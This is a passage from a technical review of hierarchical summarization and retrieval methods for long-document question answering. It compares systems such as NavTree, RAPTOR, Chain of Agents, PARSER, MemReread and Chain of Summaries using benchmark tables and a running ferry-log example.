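NavTree cuts a document into chunks of about 100 tokens and joins neighbours in pairs, level by level, up to a single root. Each upper node holds a few representative sentences copied from the chunks below it, so indexing needs no language model. For each question, NavTree finds the ten most similar chunks and keeps only the branches that lead to them. It then works down from the root, each time opening the node that scores best on a mix of embedding similarity and shared words. The answering model receives only original chunks, and an ordinary search fills any remaining space.

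The main comparison was with a version of RAPTOR that also used copied sentences in place of model-written summaries, so neither system paid for a language model at index time. Both used the same chunks, embeddings, answering model (GPT-4o-mini) and token limits. These are the accuracies (%) on 2,086 QuALITY questions, along with those of an ordinary search that combines embeddings and keywords without a tree:

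| Tokens passed to the answering model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR with copied sentences | 59.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| NavTree | 60.3 | 65.8 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Combined search without a tree | 61.2 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 77.0 |

NavTree's lead over RAPTOR is statistically significant at the two larger limits. On QASPER, the two systems did not differ significantly at any limit.

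Copied sentences may make poor summaries, so Jayraj and colleagues also tested RAPTOR with summaries written by GPT-4o, on 369 questions about 20 articles. At 256 tokens, this version of RAPTOR scored 7.5 points higher than NavTree. NavTree led by 4.9 points at 1,024 tokens, but by only 1.1 points, or about four questions, at 2,000 tokens.

Jayraj and colleagues attribute this pattern to crowding. When there is room for only two or three items, one summary can cover more of the document than one chunk. When there is room for ten or more, a summary often repeats what the selected chunks already contain and takes the place of a chunk from elsewhere in the document. In a test on 115 questions, the model answered 56% correctly when given one summary of copied sentences and 50% when given the best chunk below it. Only 26 questions were answered correctly with one text but not the other, 16 of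 them with the summary. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

So once the answering model can read a page or two of original text, a generic summary adds little to a good selection of passages. The study concludes that the main benefit of summary trees can come from navigation, but its own results don't give that much support either. The combined search matched NavTree on QuALITY without any tree, and using a simpler method to walk the tree changed NavTree's accuracy by about 0.1 points. NavTree's advantage over RAPTOR seems to come from passing only original text to the answering model.

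This works best when the relevant passages resemble the question, and the ferry's March entry does not. On MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of facts, NavTree had an F1 score of 0.26 at 1,024 tokens, against 0.31 for both RAPTOR and the combined search, and all three were close at 2,000. QuALITY's articles are also short enough for any current model to read whole, so the comparison there is weaker evidence about documents that need a tree.

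### Rewriting summaries to tell similar pages apart

If summaries mainly help a model find the right page, they should emphasize what distinguishes each page from the others. *VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the drug company Roche, where clinical study reports can approach a thousand pages. Two sections of such a report might both be summarized as "liver function test results" although they cover different dose groups. Both summaries are accurate, but a model looking for one dose group can't tell which section to open.

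In VistaTree, a model reads images of the pages, divides the document into spans that each cover one topic, summarizes each span and groups the summaries into a tree. It then rewrites every summary alongside those of neighbouring nodes to make the differences between them explicit. All of this happens before a question arrives. An agent then uses the summaries to choose spans and reads their page images. It can see all the leaf summaries at once (flat selection) or work down from the top of the tree (hierarchical navigation).

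The table shows F1 before and after rewriting on two sets of questions about long documents with tables and figures.

| | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|
| Flat selection | 43.4 → 43.5 | 41.9 → 43.2 |
| Hierarchical navigation | 40.0 → 42.1 | 38.0 → 38.5 |

All four scores rose, but by at most 2.1 points. The rewritten summaries in the first set were about 50% longer on average, so part of the gain may come from their length. Flat selection did better throughout, probably because an agent that starts at the top has to choose a branch from the broadest summaries, which leave out more facts.

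Cheng and colleagues also gave the model exactly the pages that contained the evidence. On the 832 MMLongBench-Doc questions that allowed a direct comparison, it scored 60.9, compared with 45.6 with flat selection. Imperfect page selection therefore lowered the score by about 15 points, including the effect of distraction from irrelevant pages. The summaries clearly helped in an earlier version with hierarchical navigation, where 49% of the nodes the agent opened contained evidence, compared with 17% for a neighbouring node picked at random.

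ReadAgent's small advantage over reading the whole text also doesn't seem to carry over to newer models. On MMLongBench-Doc, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.6 when it read whole documents and 56.8 when it searched a tree that a much smaller model had built. Using the tree cut Opus's input by 74%. Better summaries might close some of the gap, but for documents that fit in the window, this tree saved money and lowered accuracy.

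### Merging steps that return to the source

A pipeline can also use the original text while it builds the tree. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, did this to reduce invented statements, which can get worse as each layer rewrites the last. They used Llama 3.1 models to summarize 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, each over 100,000 tokens long.

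Each leaf in their pipeline passes up some original text along with its summary. The pipeline can get this text by extracting important sentences, searching the chunk for passages that match the summary, or having the model cite passages as it writes. The merging step then either works from the original passages alone (Replace) or uses them as evidence alongside the summaries (Support).

When the 8-billion-parameter model summarized the books, two of the Replace versions scored about 10 points higher than other methods on AlignScore, which automatically measures how well a summary agrees with its source. The Support versions did about as well as ordinary merging on the measures that compare a summary with its source. These measures don't count invented statements directly, and they probably favour summaries whose wording stays close to the original. Support with extracted sentences most often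 had the best score across all the measures, including those that compare a summary with one written by an expert. Ou and Lapata conclude that the summaries make the account comprehensive and the original passages keep it faithful.

This could have corrected OpenAI's model when it mistook a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, provided the attached passage made the request clear. It would help less with the ferry's filter, because searching with the summary as the query tends to find passages about what the summary already mentions, and the March summary mentions life rafts and an inspection. Higher layers choose only from passages that the layer below passed up, so they can't recover a passage that the leaf leaves out. If the merging step could search the whole log with the final question instead, it could still find the filter entry.

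### When a gist gives no reason to open the page

Suppose ReadAgent processes the ferry log with one page for each month. The June gist covers the power failure and a clogged filter, and the March gist covers the safety inspection and the new life rafts. When asked why the ferry lost power, the model opens the June page and reads that the filter clogged. That looks like a complete answer, so the model may well stop there.

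Reading that the clogged filter was finer than usual could prompt the model to look for the date of the change. But none of the other seven gists mentions filters, so a guess would have only a one-in-seven chance of finding the March page. A log covering eight years would have 95 other pages, and five guesses would have about a 5% chance of finding the right one. The parallel version of ReadAgent does worse because it has to choose all its pages before reading about the finer filter.

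A gist can often point to a fact in fewer words than it takes to state it. Suppose again that a month contains 20 facts and the gist has room for four at 25 words each. If the leaf states three facts in full and uses the remaining 25 words for eight three-word labels, such as "fuel filter replaced", the gist covers 11 facts instead of four. With only five-word labels, it could cover all 20, but the model would then have to open a page for almost every answer. So when the model can still open the source, the best generic summary may be more like an index than a short account.

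Labels help only if the leaf includes the right ones and the model recognizes their relevance. A real month of maintenance entries also contains far more than 20 facts, so some would still have no label. The pipeline would have to check every page against the question to be sure of reading the March entry, which takes as much work as giving the question to every leaf.

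## Errors that remain when every leaf sees the question

A tree can still give a wrong answer even if every leaf checks its chunk against the question. A leaf may omit a fact because nothing in its own chunk connects that fact to the question. It may also report something that only looks relevant, and the steps above will then treat it as evidence.

### Short snippets against long summaries

In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested the easiest case, in which a single document contains the whole answer. For each of 2,391 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, they gave a model five Wikipedia articles, at least one of which contained the answer. There were no merging steps, so the set-up resembles a tree with only leaves and a top.

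For the generic version, a model summarized each section of an article without seeing the question. For the question-conditioned version, it read the whole article and the question, then wrote a snippet of at most 100 words. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote both versions, and four smaller models answered questions using them. Ross and colleagues also measured answer retention, the share of articles containing the answer that still supported it after rewriting. The last column of the table averages the four answering models.

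| What the answering model read | Share of the original words | Answer retained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 100% | 98.6% | 79.0% |
| Generic summaries by Gemma | 43.5% | 97.8% | 78.6% |
| Generic summaries by Llama | 28.1% | 94.4% | 75.2% |
| Question-conditioned snippets by Gemma | 3.4% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Question-conditioned snippets by Llama | 1.7% | 95.2% | 78.8% |
| Snippets around the best keyword match | 3.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |

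Ross and colleagues conclude that conditioning on the question doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and that whether the answer survives matters most. However, each model's generic summaries were 13 to 17 times as long as its snippets. The summaries compressed the articles by at most 4 to 1, which required little selection, while the snippets compressed them by 29 or 59 to 1. A ferry leaf, at 10 to 1, lies in between. Because the comparison included no generic summaries of under 100 words, the experiment mainly shows how much space the question saves. That saving matters more in a tree than in this experiment, because a merging step has to fit many leaf outputs into one window.

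Input length also affects the answering model directly. Mistral-Nemo did better with all four sets of summaries than with the full articles, apparently because it handles long inputs poorly. Llama's snippets distracted Qwen 3.5 slightly less than the full articles did, but also helped it slightly less. With the snippets, Qwen got 78 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without any article, compared with 88 with the full articles. It got 1,052 questions right that it had answered wrong without one, compared with 1,076 with the full articles.

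The keyword snippets show that a leaf has to interpret the question as well as receive it. They were about as long as Gemma's snippets, but nearly half left out the answer. When Ross and colleagues varied the size of the Gemma model that wrote the snippets, Qwen's accuracy was 51% with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, 71% with the 4-billion, and 78% with either the 12-billion or the 27-billion.

Even the good snippets lost the answer in about 5% of articles. Ross and colleagues excluded questions whose answers must be pieced together from several documents, and they don't claim that their findings apply to such questions.

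### A birthplace that no leaf has a reason to keep

Suppose the ferry operator's files also include a staff register, and the final question is where the mechanic who fitted the finer fuel filter was born. The March log entry names him as Ewan Kerr, and the register gives his birthplace as Oban.

The March leaf can easily pick out the relevant log entry, because the question and the entry both mention the filter. The task is much harder for the leaf that reads Kerr's part of the register. Its chunk lists 60 people with their birthplaces and doesn't mention filters, so Kerr's birthplace is a bridge fact. This leaf needs the question "Where was Ewan Kerr born?", but the pipeline can't produce that question until the March leaf has returned its summary. The leaf is in much the same position as Alice in the index problem, since its input shows that a birthplace is needed but not whose.

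A strict leaf would return "NO INFORMATION", while a more lenient one might list as many people as it can. At three words each ("Ewan Kerr, Oban"), a 100-word summary fits 33 of the 60 people, so Kerr has a 55% chance of being on the list. If the register fills four chunks and a merging step combines their summaries into another 100 words, only 33 of 240 people remain, and his chance falls to 14%. The merging step also has the question, but it lacks Kerr's name, which comes from the log on another branch of the tree. A bridge fact therefore has to be kept in the summary at every step until the two branches meet.

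Sometimes the question includes a description that helps the leaf choose what to keep. If the register also lists jobs and only six of the 60 people are mechanics, the leaf can keep all six in 18 words, and the mechanics from all four chunks fit in 72 words. The March filter entry has no such label connecting it to a power failure.

It is hard to tell how much accuracy real pipelines lose this way. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* attributes its map-reduce pipeline's low score on long documents partly to context lost between chunks. That score was less than half the 0.444 for shorter documents read whole. But the model scored barely better on the long documents when it read them whole, so splitting them can't explain much of the difference.

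### Fuller reports from each leaf

Zhou and colleagues call the birthplace problem inter-chunk dependency, and tried to reduce it in LLM×MapReduce by changing what each leaf reports. The leaf extracts facts relevant to the question, explains its reasoning from them, gives an answer if it can, and rates its confidence out of five. A leaf without an answer can still pass on useful facts. For the birthplace question, it could report that its chunk lists where staff were born.

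The confidence score addresses a different problem, which is that chunks can give contradictory answers. Different leaves may use the scale differently, so every prompt includes the same short example to calibrate them. In the example, Jerry can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim gets 5, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0.

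The table shows what happened on InfiniteBench when Zhou and colleagues removed these features.

| | Retrieval | English | Code debugging | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without calibration | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| Without calibration or structured reports | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

Calibration contributed between 1 and 5 points. The structured reports made a much larger difference on everything except retrieval, where the model has to find a single hidden item. That pattern is consistent with fuller reports helping when facts have to be combined, but the English tasks also include summarization and multiple-choice questions, and no column gives results for bridge facts alone.

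With the same Llama 3 model, the full system averaged 68.7 and LongAgent averaged 53.8. LongAgent's leader groups the members' answers and picks a representative of each group at random, which Zhou and colleagues argue can discard important evidence. However, LongAgent scored slightly higher (35.4 against 34.7) on open-ended English questions, the InfiniteBench task most like the birthplace question, so the results are weak evidence that structured reports prevent the loss of bridge facts.

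### Notes that pass from chunk to chunk

In *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), "workers" read the chunks in order. Each worker receives the question, its own chunk and the previous worker's notes, then writes updated notes for the next worker. A manager answers from the last set of notes. OpenAI's book summarizer also passed earlier summaries forward, but its leaves normally had no question to help them choose what to record.

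This solves the birthplace problem if the maintenance log comes before the staff register. The worker that reads the register then has Kerr's name in its notes and can select the right birthplace to keep.

Zhang and colleagues compared the chain with two parallel designs, using a PaLM 2 model with an 8,000-token window. In one, each worker decides whether its chunk is useful and, if so, sends notes directly to the manager. In the other, each worker answers separately and the final answer is chosen by majority vote. Scores are F1, except for QuALITY, which is scored by exact match.

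| | Average number of chunks | Chain-of-Agents | Parallel notes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.35 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 43.0 |
| MuSiQue | 2.88 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 26.7 |
| NarrativeQA | 12.45 | 25.3 | 17.0 | 11.3 |
| QASPER | 1.12 | 37.2 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| QuALITY | 1.31 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 59.3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the chain's lead to communication between workers. Its 7.7-point lead on MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting several facts, supports this. But the chain also leads by 5.8 points on QASPER, where at most 12% of papers can have needed more than one chunk. A single-chunk paper has only one worker, so the main remaining difference is that the parallel worker may declare its chunk useless. Some of the parallel design's losses may therefore come from workers that wrongly rejected a relevant chunk.

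Chunk order also affects the score. When the workers read the MuSiQue texts from last chunk to first, the score fell to 29.8, almost the same as for parallel notes. A chain helps with a bridge fact only if the chunk that explains its relevance comes earlier. On HotpotQA, reversing the order lowered the score by less than 2 points, and a random order did better than the original. Removing the manager and letting the last worker answer lowered the MuSiQue score by 10 points.

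When Zhou and colleagues reran the chain on InfiniteBench with Llama 3, it averaged only 16.0 and found a hidden passkey just 9% of the time, whereas LongAgent almost always found it. A chain has to keep such an item through every later rewrite of the notes. But the low scores may partly reflect Zhou and colleagues' setup, because the chain also had about 12 chunks to get through on NarrativeQA, where it beat both parallel designs.

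*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the order problem in a newer chain, MemAgent, which learns through reinforcement learning to update a limited memory as it reads chunks in order. The question was whether the director of *Everything's Ducky* or the director of *Karthika* died first. In a text of 6,400 paragraphs, the directors' death dates appeared in paragraphs 483 and 3,911, but the paragraphs that named them as the directors came after paragraph 5,500. MemAgent had the question at every step but didn't record either date, because nothing it had read by then connected either man to the films. Its final memory contained both names but no dates.

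Li and colleagues then tested 512 questions of this type in texts of 894,000 tokens. Reversing the order of the evidence sharply lowered the accuracy of MemAgent and of ReMemR1, a version that can look up its earlier notes but can't recover facts it never wrote down.

### New questions after the first pass

The other way to give the register's leaf Kerr's name is to let it read again. *Tree of Agents* (2025) comes close to this. Each agent reads its chunk and proposes an answer, then sees the evidence the others found and chooses whose findings to use. XpandA, the system in *Long Context Scaling* (2025), carries a list of unsolved sub-questions from chunk to chunk, along with the answers found so far. A planner that writes each worker's instructions only at the start, as in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), can instruct a worker to find a mechanic's birthplace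 but can't yet name the mechanic.

*MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary MemAgent pass. The model then checks whether its memory is sufficient. If not, it writes a sub-question, rereads the whole text with that sub-question in view, and adds only the sub-question and its answer to the main memory. It can do this up to three times. If the first pass found Kerr's name, for example, the model could reread the register to find his birthplace.

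The system averaged 58.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, in texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Without rereading, it scored 47.1%. Ji and colleagues also tried a version without sub-questions, which read four copies of the text in a row with the original question and scored 54.4%. So about two thirds of the gain came from rereading with notes from earlier passes, and the rest from the sub-questions. Rereading plausibly helps because the notes may already contain the missing name by the second pass.

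MemReread takes three to four times as long as MemAgent. A faster version uses a keyword search to pick an eighth of the chunks for each rereading. It takes 1.4 times as long as MemAgent and scores 53.1%, because the search sometimes misses the chunk that matters.

PARSER, Li and colleagues' own system, sends new questions to all the chunks at once. A lead model, which never sees the text, writes a query, and a small reader at each chunk returns a quotation and a short answer, or "Unknown". The lead uses the findings to write the next query, for up to 12 rounds. For the two films, it first queried for the directors, then for when each had died. Instead of the final question, each reader gets a narrower one that its chunk may be able to answer, so the birthplace is no longer a bridge fact by the time the lead queries for it.

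With 4-billion-parameter models, PARSER averaged 84.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 78.9% for ReMemR1 and 78.6% for MemAgent. At 896,000 tokens, it led both by at least 12 points, and the order of the evidence barely affected PARSER's results. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the accuracy, since PARSER averaged 74.4% without it. But untrained MemAgent scored only 45.1%, so the design also helps.

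A text of 896,000 tokens has about 219 chunks, and every query goes to all of them. The readers can reuse the processed text from earlier rounds and work in parallel, which shortens the wait. Answering one question at a time, PARSER took 78 seconds and MemAgent took 876, though PARSER used two GPUs and MemAgent used one. With 16 questions running at once, PARSER averaged 59 seconds per question and MemAgent averaged 102.

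The scores from the two papers aren't comparable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reads the whole text, scored 56.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in Ji and colleagues' test and 88.2% at its highest reasoning setting in Li and colleagues' test. Each group assembled its own long texts, and Li and colleagues also accepted answers that contained the reference answer or were part of it. MemReread's 1.6-point lead over DeepSeek is therefore less reliable than comparisons within either paper.

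### Leaves that find something in every chunk

Li and colleagues also describe a failure in the opposite direction. The system had to name the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia. One reader had a chunk about Grand Duchess Elena Vladimirovna of Russia and returned the sentence "Her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark." Another reader returned evidence for the correct answer, Prince Archil of Imereti. The lead model chose Prince Nicholas, probably because that finding looked more direct.

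The quotation was genuine and the chunk fully supported it, so a rule against invented text would not have caught the mistake. Zhou and colleagues' confidence scores might not have helped either. In the calibration example, the score depends on how well the chunk supports a claim, so a claim about the wrong Elena could still get 5 points.

The risk grows with the length of the text. If each of *n* chunks without relevant information has a probability *f* of producing a false finding, independently of the others, the probability of at least one is

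$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With *f* = 1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 7% for the seven irrelevant chunks in an eight-chunk log and 89% for 218 irrelevant chunks. Leaves can miss a relevant fact only in the one or two chunks that contain it, however long the text is, but they can wrongly find relevance in hundreds of chunks, and each further query adds more chances to do so.

Li and colleagues call such failures occasional and don't give a rate, but their test of different readers provides indirect evidence. The table shows accuracy on the same 128 HotpotQA questions as the amount of irrelevant text increases.

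| Length of the text in tokens | 7,000 | 112,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with 2 billion parameters | 82.6% | 77.9% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Readers with 4 billion parameters | 85.7% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 85.4% |

As the input grows from 112,000 to 896,000 tokens, the chunk size and the evidence stay the same, and only the number of chunks without evidence increases. With the smaller readers, accuracy fell by about 9 points, or 11 questions, most likely because they returned more false findings than the lead model could filter out. With the larger readers, accuracy hardly changed, so they either made few such mistakes or made ones that the lead model could detect.

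The lead model did recognize some of these errors. Asked about the pilots of the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*, one reader named the painter Jean Metzinger because its chunk mentioned a painting called *L'Oiseau bleu*. The lead model ignored that answer and sent further questions about the two remaining candidates.

A question can also contain a false premise. Suppose someone asks which failed inspection led to the ferry's power failure, but the ferry passed its inspection in March. A leaf could say that it passed, but it could also report a minor remark by the inspector as the failure. The merging steps would then receive a remark that seems to confirm the premise, without the statement that the ferry passed.

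The main scores for PARSER don't measure how often this happens, because Li and colleagues built every test text around the evidence for its question, so the system never had to conclude that there was no answer. Its instructions also tell the lead model not to give up easily and to rephrase its query if nothing comes back. That suits questions that have an answer, but when there is none, each new attempt is another chance of a false finding.

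Ross and colleagues let their snippet writers say that a document contained nothing relevant. They don't report how often the writers used this option or how often they should have.

### Reducing both kinds of error

Letting leaves return "nothing relevant" shortens the input to the next step. In a single pass, though, this can delete a bridge fact, and the QASPER comparison suggests that a worker may reject even a chunk that contains the whole answer. The option is safer in a system like PARSER, where a reader that returns "Unknown" to one query will see the same chunk again with the next query. A designer with only one pass could tell the leaves to return "nothing relevant" only if the chunk contains none of the types of fact the question needs. The leaf that reads the register would then have to keep birthplaces.

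Quotations let a program check that a finding appears in the chunk, using an ordinary text search. To catch the wrong Elena, the lead model also needs to know where the quotation came from. PARSER's readers return the sentence about "her husband" without the article's title or the surrounding sentences, and Li and colleagues identify this missing context as one cause of the error. The title alone would probably have been enough. The readers lack context too, because the query leaves out what the lead model has already learned. If the query had described Elene as the daughter of Heraclius II of Georgia, the reader with the Russian chunk would have had a reason to return "Unknown".

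A short generic summary beside each question-conditioned one could help with both errors. A line such as "staff register, 60 people with birthplaces" would show where a higher step could send its next question. A line recording that the ferry passed its March inspection would contradict the false premise. The pipeline can write these lines once, at index time, and reuse them for every question. But they take up room in the merging steps, since 20 words for each of 219 chunks comes to almost 4,400 words. It would make sense to keep them outside the tree and have the top step consult them only when the findings conflict or something is missing.

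Changing the wording takes almost no extra work. The top step could replace "Which failed inspection led to the power failure?" with "What were the results of the inspections before 14 June?" and "What did the mechanic find after the engines stopped?" Neither question presupposes that an inspection failed. But neutral wording can also be too broad. A leaf asked for everything about engines is less likely to mention the filter than one asked about possible causes of a power failure, so the rewritten question should drop the doubtful premise but keep the purpose.

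## Writing summaries for questions guessed in advance

Writing a hedged summary requires some idea of what people will ask, but at index time there is often no record of real questions. A language model can instead read the text and write its own questions, which stand in for the question distribution.

*Chain of Summaries* (Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech, 2025) uses questions guessed in advance to choose which facts a summary keeps. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) has a model anticipate questions so that it can do some of the reasoning before anyone asks. Both papers report clear gains, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from guessing the questions well.

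### How Chain of Summaries revises a draft

AI agents read more and more web pages, and Brach and colleagues propose that site owners give them a short plain-text summary of each page. Since the owner can't know what an agent will want, the summary has to cover as many likely questions as possible. The procedure, with the settings that generally worked best, is:

1. A model writes an ordinary summary of the page.
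2. The model writes questions and short answers about the page, and the program sets some of them aside for validation.
3. The model tries to answer the remaining questions from the summary alone.
4. The program picks one question that the model got wrong.
5. The model receives the page, the current summary and that question, and rewrites the summary so that it contains the answer but stays short.
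6. After ten rounds of steps 3 to 5, the program keeps the version that does best on the validation questions.

The model can't answer "What kind of fuel filter did the mechanic fit?" from the leaf's first summary. If that is one of the questions generated from the ferry's March entries, a later version of the summary may mention the finer filter. If no question is about the filter, the program can't detect the omission.

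With *n* generated questions, the loop tries to raise the share of them that the summary *S* answers:

$$\hat{C}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S \text{ answers question } j]$$

This estimates how well the summary covers the questions the model writes, rather than those users ask. The validation questions guard against a summary that fits only the questions used to revise it. On a real website, though, the same model would usually write both sets, so the validation questions couldn't reveal that users ask about other things. The model is told to write questions about "important information from the text", so it decides what is important.

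### Scores on unseen questions

Brach and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions with accompanying documents. TriviaQA has trivia questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and SQuAD has questions about passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how scores on unseen questions changed when a Chain of Summaries summary replaced a plain one. The same model wrote the questions, the summaries and the answers.

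| | TriviaQA (F1) | TruthfulQA (ROUGE-L) | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 → 0.80 | 10.67 → 12.69 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 8.89 → 14.77 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.48 → 0.60 | 7.35 → 10.71 | 0.14 → 0.16 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini's revised summaries averaged 171 tokens and the full texts averaged 11,220, a compression of 66 to 1. Yet the model scored only 0.76 with the full texts. Compared with their results on the summaries, the two smaller models did even worse with the full texts (0.51 and 0.41), probably because they handle long inputs poorly.

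GPT-4o-mini's plain summaries averaged only 77 tokens, so some of its 7-point gain may come from added length. But length can't explain everything, because Llama's revised summaries did much better than its plain ones despite being slightly shorter (223 tokens against 251). Chain of Density, which also rewrites a summary several times but aims to include more names and other entities, scored 0.73 with GPT-4o-mini, no better than the plain summary.

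The SQuAD results are hard to use because GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.28 even with the full text. SQuAD's answers are quotations from that text, so a model that reads it should find most of them. There may have been a mistake in the set-up, such as in how questions were matched to documents.

Brach and colleagues calculate that summarizing a 10,000-token page for guessed questions takes about 133,000 tokens and starts to save tokens overall after about 14 questions, compared with rereading the page each time. A plain summary takes about 10,400 tokens and saves tokens overall by the second question. Guessing questions therefore makes the summary take about 13 times as many tokens to write.

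### Lucky versions and remembered answers

The paper gives two accounts of how the program chooses the final summary. According to the method section, the program chooses a version using the validation questions and then scores it on a separate test set. But the score is defined as the highest average F1 that any version reaches, and the paper applies this score to the test questions. If the program chose the best of ten versions on the test questions, the results are too high, because a plain summary has only one version.

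The effect could be large, since a document needed only three test questions to qualify. Suppose the revisions were no better than the plain summary on average, but for one document in five, one of the ten versions happened to answer one more of the three questions. Picking that version would raise the average by 1/5 × 1/3, or about 7 points, as much as GPT-4o-mini's gain on TriviaQA.

One of the other settings allows a partial check. In it, the model revised the summary once, using 50 questions, so there was only one version to choose from. With generated questions, Llama scored 0.52, the same as with a plain summary, and Qwen fell from 0.48 to 0.40. This doesn't prove that the other gains were luck, because 50 questions at once may overload a small model. But comparing one round with ten also means comparing one attempt with the best of ten.

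The other problem is that GPT-4o-mini may have answered from memory. TriviaQA's questions are about well-known people, books and events, and a 77-token summary 146 times shorter than its source can hardly contain the answers to most questions about that source. The model nevertheless scored 0.73 with such summaries. The prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the content didn't include the answer, but models don't always follow such instructions. A test with no text would have shown how many questions the model could answer from memory, as it did for GPT-3 on NarrativeQA.

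The paper's own example, a revised summary about Sherlock Holmes, supports this. The paper separately prints three TriviaQA questions about him: who was Moriarty's second in command (Colonel Moran), what headwear people associate with Holmes (a deerstalker), and in which London magazine he first appeared (*The Strand*). The summary contains none of these answers, though many models would be able to answer the questions without it. It does contain the answers to two of three generated questions about Holmes, those about his creator and the year he first appeared, but not the one about his address.

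According to the same summary, *The Hound of the Baskervilles* "features Holmes's return after death". The novel brought Holmes back to readers, but its story is set before his apparent death. A summary that collects short answers to separate questions can easily lose that kind of context.

### How far the gains carry over to new questions

Brach and colleagues also scored each summary on the questions used to revise it, which they call memorization. Comparing these scores with those on questions the summary writer hasn't seen shows how much of the improvement carries over. The table gives the gain over a plain summary in F1 points (F1 multiplied by 100), first on the questions used in revision and then on the unseen ones.

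| | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 / 7 | 6.3 / 2.0 | 5 / 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18 / 10 | 11.0 / 5.9 | 11 / 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 / 12 | 27.5 / 3.4 | 23 / 2 |

Except for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, revised summaries gained at most about half as much on unseen questions as on the questions used to revise them, and often much less. In the most extreme case, Qwen's summaries on TruthfulQA gained 27.5 points on the questions used to revise them and about an eighth of that on unseen ones.

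Adding more questions per round made this worse. With one round of 50 generated questions, Qwen's score on the questions used in revision rose from 0.23 to 0.56, but its score on unseen questions fell below that of the plain summary, which was written without guessed questions. The answers to the 50 questions seem to have pushed out facts needed to answer the others.

To see whether generated questions are good enough, Brach and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with human-written questions from the dataset's training set. The scores on unseen questions were almost the same:

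| | Revised with generated questions | Revised with human questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.58 |

They conclude that a site owner without real questions can use generated ones. That may be right, but a less encouraging possible explanation is that any set of specific questions helps by making a model write a denser summary. The human questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, so they were a much better forecast. If the forecast mattered a lot, they should have produced clearly better results than the generated questions.

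On the questions used in revision, the plain summaries scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.23 with the three models for both generated and human questions. Two different sets of questions would be unlikely to produce the same three scores. This makes the gap between seen and unseen questions less reliable, but it doesn't affect the comparison on unseen questions.

### Preparing conclusions instead of summaries

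A reasoning model normally starts thinking when it receives a question *q* together with a context *c*, which can be a document, a code repository or an earlier conversation. Often the context was available long before. Lin and colleagues let the model use this idle time to write a new version of the context, *c′*, which includes conclusions that might be useful later. When the question arrives, the model answers from *c′*. If *B* is the number of tokens the model would otherwise need for the answer and *b* the smaller number it needs after preparation, the two procedures are

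$$T_B(q, c) \to a \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(c) \to c', \quad T_b(q, c') \to a$$

For example, in one context, Yusuf has a 10-square-yard grape field with 87 grapes on every two-thirds of a square yard, and he can harvest every 12 months. Before any question arrives, a model can work out that each harvest yields 1,305 grapes. If the question is then how many grapes he can harvest in two years, the model only has to double that number.

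A summary leaves facts out to save space, whereas this method can keep all of them and add conclusions. Given the whole ferry log, for example, a model could work out in advance that the filter that clogged in June was the finer one fitted in March. Lin and colleagues' mathematical contexts are only a few sentences long, so *c′* may well be longer than *c*. If a leaf leaves out a fact, the question can become unanswerable, whereas a useless conclusion uses some tokens and may distract the model a little.

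Lin and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 grade-school problems from GSM-Symbolic and 60 harder ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition, splitting each problem into a context and a final question. With preparation, models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth of the tokens at question time. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on GSM-Symbolic and 18% on AIME. The gains were limited for OpenAI's o1, and on GSM-Symbolic five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

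With a large enough budget at question time, models did slightly better on GSM-Symbolic without preparation. Lin and colleagues suspect that conclusions about other possible questions distracted the prepared models. A test with 33 real changes to two software projects gave a similar result. The agent could study the code and related changes in advance, which helped when it had few steps for the task itself. With more steps, the unprepared agent was better at changing the right files, because the prepared one tended to edit too many.

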